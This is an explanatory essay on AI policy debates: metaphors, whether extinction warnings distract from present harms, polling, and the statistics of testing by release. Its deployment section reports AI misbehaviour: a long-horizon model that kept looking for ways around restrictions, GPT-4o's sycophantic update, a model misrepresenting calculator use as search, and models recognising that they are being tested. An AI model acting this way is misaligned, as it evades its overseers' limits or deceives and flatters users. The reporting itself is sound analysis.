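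Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people accept the author's remedy. They see the same habit in government policy. Biden's 2023 executive order triggered regulation based on the computing power used to train a model, which assumes that more computing means more danger. Trump's 2025 order on AI leadership resembles the accelerationist story. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments instead run small trials, keep public records of actual harms and make it easier for victims to get redress.

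The charge of fatalism is least convincing against critics of present harms, who insist that people can reshape a technology or refuse to build it. A single text also cannot represent everyone in a group. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge a difficulty with their own remedy. Nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which they discuss, studies both loss of control and present harms, so a government does not have to choose between the two.

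### Which came first, the metaphor or the policy

Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers. A policy that matches a metaphor may not have resulted from it, because an official who already wants the policy can choose a metaphor to defend it. American commanders described the internet as a "domain" of war, like land or sea, and Maas says this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But commanders who wanted a larger role in cybersecurity would have had good reason to describe the internet that way.

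A metaphor can persuade people even when the person using it does not believe it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China helps to get anything done. But when lobbyists use a comparison and get the result they wanted, the comparison may not be the reason. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, warned that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them.

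Dates would help show whether a comparison inspired a policy or was used to justify one that officials already wanted. If officials drafted a chip rule before any of them described AI as a race, the comparison probably did not inspire it. Officials acting against their own interests would suggest that a comparison did influence them, for instance if people with close ties to chipmakers restricted chip sales because they feared losing the race.

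An experiment would be more reliable than the interviews Oldenburg and Papyshev propose, since people may not notice a metaphor's influence, as the crime study suggested. Researchers could give several hundred legislative staff the same facts about chip exports, describe the situation to half of them as a race and to the rest as trade in a general-purpose technology, and ask each person to rank the options. The researchers would need to ask about several policies, because people could agree that AI is a race and still disagree about selling chips.

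The best evidence of whether a comparison influenced a past decision would be private memos, like those Kaplan used to trace what happened after Reagan saw *WarGames*. The public can begin requesting records from Biden's White House in January 2030.

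## Does fear of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

In the summer of 2023, after a run of public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, critics argued that the warnings themselves did harm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that people were using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that playing down existing harms shifted money and lawmakers' attention away from them. The idea also appealed to at least one AI company. Nick Clegg of Meta worried that speculative predictions would crowd out more immediate problems.

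The distraction hypothesis combines at least four claims. Talk of extinction might make the public less worried about immediate harms, lead journalists to cover them less, lead funders to spend less on them, or lead lawmakers to neglect them. Evidence on one claim does not settle the others. For example, a foundation could move its whole budget from research on bias to research on alignment without voters noticing, and a parliament could fail to act for years while voters worried about their jobs.

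People and institutions have only so much attention, which is the usual argument that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms. But attention to extinction risk could come at the expense of other topics, such as climate change or sport, rather than wrongful arrests or biased software. It could also make people more interested in AI generally, including its everyday harms.

### Three experiments with headlines

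*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the claim about public concern. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in topic but not in style. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant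 their impact would be if they happened.

The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that several could fall below 0.05 by chance, so they also adjusted the *p*-values upwards.

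| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
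| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made people think it was more capable of both. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

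One result does fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted *p*-value was just above the usual significance threshold. The third experiment's estimate was slightly positive, and its results are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would not matter much even if it were real. But the third experiment was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and it asked everyone to rate every statement, while the second gave each person one statement of each type.

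The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi more fairly write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Their control group read nothing, so some of the changes may come from reading about AI in general rather than about extinction in particular.

The ratings are also an imperfect test. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is surprising if they were comparing human extinction with biased software. They may have been using the scale just to indicate that both would be bad. A person can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which to put on the front page. Each participant read five headlines once, in 2024, so these experiments, like those on metaphors, reveal little about the effects of years of exposure. They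 also can't show what funders or legislators would do.

### Which warnings people say would move them

Asking people to choose between messages comes closer to the editor's problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

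Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last overall. Most groups ranked it last or second-last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if they all work. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the score for mental health. Without it, the theme averaged about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. The test also didn't measure action, since nobody signed or sent anything.

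Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They believe the danger of extinction is real and it is their main worry, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain its poor score. But the foundation had already recommended jobs and relationships as campaign themes after a survey in five countries that June, and the test supported that advice.

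Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the theory because it affected opinion about a threat to everyone. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities.

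Their advice almost reverses the distraction hypothesis. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing and outside audits, could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their focus groups suggest this could be difficult, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

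### The polls of autumn 2026

The paper forecast that building a popular movement around catastrophic risk would be "difficult, or even counterproductive". Less than a year later, extinction was front-page news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

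These figures do not necessarily refute the forecast. Trippenbach and colleagues already knew of polls in which about 60% of people worried about losing control of AI, but they doubted that the worry would lead to action. Pollsters have also asked about extinction in very different ways, so it is unclear how much the worry has grown.

| Poll | When | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
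| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% of voters |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% of adults |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% of adults |
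| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% of adults |

Someone who thinks extinction is possible but not a high risk could consistently count towards the 73% and not the 33%. The 2023 figure, from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), is a reason to doubt that public concern arose suddenly in 2026. But the think tank behind that poll favours caution about AI, and YouGov, which conducted it, recruits from people who sign up to take surveys.

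Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found that more people were negative than positive about AI in all five. The surveys' wording affected how many people were positive, especially when they could choose a middle answer. Roser left out all surveys that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas a survey with a random sample found 3%.

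Fear of extinction does not seem to have strongly reduced Americans' concern about everyday harms from AI in 2026. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). By late September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53%, a change well within the margin of error. Other events in those six months could have affected the figure, but a strong distraction effect would probably have produced a larger drop.

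Worry about jobs had already been rising. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%.

When pollsters ask about several dangers, extinction usually ranks below more familiar ones. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 54% saw a high risk of it increasing inequality. That is roughly the order Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted. YouGov found a larger gap in March, when about twice as many people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation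 (84%) and privacy (83%) as feared that a technology would end the human race.

The public's worries about AI also seem to occur together more than they compete. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. In the October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of inequality (66% to 36%) and of extinction (40% to 24%). Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on an Associated Press-NORC poll from the same month, in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also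 mentioned *The Terminator*.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran a survey experiment in December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, with little difference between the three settings. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, so fear of AI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting protection in ordinary settings such as workplaces. However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured fear of AI in general and could not randomly assign it, so they did not test whether fear of extinction stops people from wanting such protection.

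### Concern without votes

Most of these polls measure how concerned people are, not how they rank AI against other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction without naming AI, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference.

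A belief that adds so little to the importance people assign to AI is unlikely to take much attention from anything else. The poll came before the summer's incidents, though, and salience may have risen since.

AI was not voters' main concern in the midterm elections on 3 November. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) found that the economy was the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Data centre construction was the part of the AI debate that became a prominent election issue. Birnbaum reported that by March, 65% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In October, 72% were opposed. These immediate harms remained a campaign issue despite two months of headlines about extinction.

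Hanna and Bender, however, were writing about other harms, such as wrongful arrests and biased decisions. The risks that The Pulse of NH lists don't include wrongful benefit decisions either. People falsely accused of fraud may well get too little attention, but if so, they are competing for it with jobs, hackers and electricity bills as well as with extinction. Most voters can imagine losing their job to a machine, but far fewer expect a computer to accuse them of fraud.

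### News coverage and searches

There is less evidence on news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines from early 2023, which found that alarmist coverage of AI often had existential themes. The research does not show what journalists would have written instead. Without the extinction story, an editor might have run one about biased software, or one about ChatGPT passing an exam.

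Google searches are a rough guide to what readers cared about. Searches for several critics who focus on present harms, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute, were about as common after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 as before, or more common. In a simple regression on searches since January 2022, interest in existential risk had no effect distinguishable from zero on searches for most people and topics associated with present harms. It was linked to more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright. The regression cannot rule out other causes, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

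Several critics of the extinction warnings, including Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This is not surprising, since reporters covering an alarming claim often want to quote someone who disputes it. But these new followers might mostly have wanted to read about the dispute, and critics have less time to write about housing or policing when they are answering claims about extinction.

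Later search data suggest that events affect attention more than campaigns do. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" up to September 2025. Searches about extinction peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning. The international summit on AI safety that November had little effect. Searches about suicide jumped after news reports of particular deaths. The largest jump came in August 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Searches about regulation rose at the same time and searches about extinction rose slightly, so in this case a present harm seems to have drawn attention to catastrophic risk as well as to itself.

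A proper test would count the news stories about each kind of harm every week and check whether stories about bias or wrongful decisions become rarer when extinction is in the news. It would have to control for major model releases, which probably increase AI stories of every kind.

### Money

Philanthropists kept funding work on present harms after the warnings of 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest.

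These are a few grants from funders who already cared about the subject, and foundations can take many months to approve a grant. But more funding followed in October 2025, when ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on areas such as work, education and democracy. That is more than the $336 million AlgorithmWatch counted in Open Philanthropy's grants for safety research, although the two figures cover different periods and the $500 million is a pledge.

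Research on alignment has grown too. In July 2025, for example, the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for it. Work on present harms might have grown faster without competition from alignment research, but grant records don't show what donors and young scientists would otherwise have chosen.

American researchers who study present harms lost funding in 2025. That April the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, began cancelling hundreds of grants and named diversity and misinformation as subjects that no longer fitted its priorities. The Trump administration's hostility to those subjects is enough to explain the cuts. Fear of an AI takeover had no obvious role, especially as the same administration dismissed much of the talk about AI safety.

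### Laws

Whittaker and Buolamwini were most worried about the effect on lawmakers. The first major test of this concern was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the one-sentence warning. It covered dangerous capabilities in the most powerful models, but also bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". The British summit a few days later gave critics more grounds for complaint, because three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

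Since then, the European Union and American lawmakers have acted on both kinds of danger.

| Measure | Date | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on uses such as social scoring and reading workers' emotions | In force February 2025 | Present harms |
| US Take It Down Act, against sharing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes | May 2025 | Present harms |
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful | In force August 2025 | Both |
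| California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports from leading developers | September 2025 | Catastrophe |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots and self-harm | October 2025 | Present harms |
| New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 | December 2025 | Catastrophe |

Concern about catastrophe did not stop California from acting on chatbots. Its governor signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and SB 243, which addresses companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other. Both laws took effect in January 2026. That May, American websites also had to begin removing reported nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours.

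Laws against wrongful automated decisions have done worse. The same month he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado postponed its law against discrimination by algorithms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act's rules for the most powerful models stayed in force.

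This pattern could support the distraction hypothesis and deserves to be taken seriously, but officials gave other reasons for their decisions. Newsom objected that SB 7 would burden businesses that used harmless tools. The Commission said the technical standards were late, and it was under pressure to make European companies more competitive. Rules on automated decisions also face much broader opposition than SB 53, because they affect every employer, bank and agency that uses such software, while SB 53 affects a handful of AI companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state laws on AI. He singled out Colorado's on the grounds that it might force AI systems to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

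The British institute is a closer fit because it dropped a present harm from its priorities to concentrate on graver ones. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its early plans included research on AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

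However, the new remit also included fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The change came three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Ministers who wanted to please Washington had reason to drop both the word "safety" and the subject of bias. Concern about national security, rather than fear of an AI takeover, seems to have displaced bias here, although politicians can easily combine the two concerns in a speech.

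### When a trade-off is a distraction

Proof that funding had moved from work on bias to work on alignment would not settle whether attention to extinction is a distraction. A hospital that moves nurses from a skin clinic to an epidemic is making a trade-off, but nobody would call the epidemic a distraction unless they thought it was imaginary. The answer for AI depends on how likely extinction is and whether the work does anything to prevent it.

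In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI's risks between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified the points on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, such as whether other AI systems could contain a dangerous one, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 11% were about values. On jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

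One podcast's guests, many of them technologists, are a poor sample of the people who argue about distraction. They also rarely have to divide a budget. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to help a family wrongly accused of fraud today or reduce a small risk to everyone later. Speakers often don't state these values, and Koçak and colleagues had to infer more than 40% of the value judgments in their data.

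But if they are broadly right, better evidence about the risks would change more minds than further argument about who is distracting whom. Someone who shares Hubinger's view of the danger will not stop working on it after learning that a grant for bias research went elsewhere.

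## The case for release as a form of testing

Some AI developers argue that much of the evidence about AI's risks can come only from real use. OpenAI, the best-known defender of iterative deployment, releases its systems in stages partly for this reason. A release's value as a test depends on how many failures the company can detect and whether it is looking for the right ones.

### OpenAI's argument

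OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. If progress is gradual, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying how people use the current one, whereas with a single leap they could learn little from earlier systems about the one that mattered.

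OpenAI also argues that theory and laboratory tests miss real uses, and its experience with GPT-3 supports this. When it opened the model to outside developers in 2020, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't foreseen or had expected to be less common. These misuses included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

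Finally, proponents argue that gradual releases give society time to adapt. A school that first encounters a weak chatbot can rethink its homework before a stronger one arrives. This is a real benefit, but it has little to do with testing, and it requires releases to come slowly enough for schools to keep up.

Much of the argument depends on each system resembling the one before. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI partly agrees, describing lessons from earlier models in its post as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

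### Limits and later statements

OpenAI expects that some future models may be too dangerous to release, even considering their benefits. It might instead test these models in secure settings, give only trusted users access, or release something a model made rather than the model itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model whose capabilities reach a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. For models that reach the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of its board.

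In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, but Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). DW reported that the company also said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI was apparently willing to start with a small release but did not want the government to routinely control access to its models.

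A month later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release.

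This case is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. However, limited use inside the company was enough to reveal them, so it does not show that the public had to be involved. The case also raises doubts about gradual progress, because experience with earlier models would have been a poor guide to this one. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it.

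After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. Releasing models gradually does not prevent harm that occurs before the first release. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

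### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's best-known early staged release was GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs before it stopped making sense. The company announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Some critics suspected that withholding it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

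In its 2025 post, OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there who had worked closely on the release, objected that none of the caution depended on that belief. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared lessons at each step. He also worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, who would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" or the company would "just keep shipping".

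Brundage does not oppose learning from release, since he was the first author of OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3. He also seems to be right about the history, because publishing GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months was iterative deployment. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, so its caution looks excessive now. But nobody could have known that in February, and the early releases gave OpenAI a way to find out.

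### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers hold *n* separate conversations with a chatbot, and each has the same chance *p* of going badly wrong. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they will want to know how high *p* could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

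(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so the testers can rule out such rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

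After 10,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be far smaller, or zero, but the testers cannot tell from this test. To lower the limit to one failure a day, they would need 300 million clean conversations. A public release would produce that many conversations in three days, which is the best statistical reason to learn from real use.

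The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a company's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, a clean record rules out only failure rates above 30/*n*, rather than 3/*n*.

It also assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the 10,000 test conversations are 100 scripts, each in 100 trivially different wordings, and the chatbot treats all versions of a script alike. The testers then have only 100 independent trials, and the failure rate could be about 3%, which is 3 million failures a day at 100 million conversations a day.

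A bigger problem arises when real use differs from the test. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 is with someone in a mental health crisis, it could fail in all 100,000 of those conversations each day. A test that included none of them would not detect these failures, however many other conversations it included. People who want a chatbot to misbehave will also look for requests that make it fail, so the failure rate in real use depends partly on how hard they try.

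### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with real conversations between users and an earlier model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a message from the user and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. After the release, the researchers measure the same behaviours in real conversations to see how well the test predicted them.

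OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests a method that replays past conversations with a new model before its release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in only 7. The new model also seemed less likely to realise that it was being tested in replayed conversations than in traditional tests. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

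The method can still be badly wrong. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed.

Testing before release is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. At 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day.

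Replaying conversations requires records of conversations from earlier releases, so it supports OpenAI's claim that a company learns something from each release about the next. But it also lets the company learn some of this before it releases a new model, which makes it harder to justify a release as the only way to learn it.

### How many miles are enough

Car makers faced the same statistical problem before chatbots became popular. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

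Harder questions need far more driving, while more common failures need less.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
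| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling self-driving cars, companies could not prove by test-driving alone that the cars would cause fewer deaths. They recommended simulations and other methods, followed by pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Even then, they expected some uncertainty to remain when the public began using the cars.

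Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far (271.3 million miles) without a human driver. Besides the fall in injury crashes that Skorburg cites, the company reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. That works out at about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

The value of these figures depends on the human crash rates they are compared with. Waymo takes those rates from police reports in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Crashes count against Waymo regardless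 of who was at fault.

The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars, so it does not show that Waymo is 95% safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, and its current cities get very little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also keeps updating the system, so not all of the miles apply to the latest version.

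Despite these limits, the evidence on serious crashes is strong, because the gap between 3 and 58 is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

Waymo itself uses release to supplement earlier testing, not replace it. Before releasing each version, it decides whether that version is safe enough using a "safety case", a structured argument backed by test results. It describes the crash data as a later check on that decision.

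### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic: it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thinks several changes combined to cause this, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

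OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts and released the update.

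The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in use for up to five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

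OpenAI takes this as evidence that its tests will not catch everything and that real use helps it spot problems. That is true, and the company found the fault and reversed it quickly. But it had already received a warning from testing and overruled it. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. More users would have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong conclusion.

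OpenAI later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its measurements looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but most of them improve testing before release.

### What turns use into evidence

People can use a system for years without anyone learning much from it. The government recorded many of Robodebt's errors as successes because it treated people who could not disprove a debt as if they owed it. Use counts as evidence only if a company or agency monitors for the failures that matter, including ones that users don't complain about or may even enjoy.

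It also needs a comparison group. If complaints about a chatbot double in the month after an update, the update may be the cause, or people may have learned how to complain from a news story. If the company had randomly kept half of its users on the old version, it could compare the two groups. Waymo cannot assign crashes at random, so it has to construct its human benchmark with great care.

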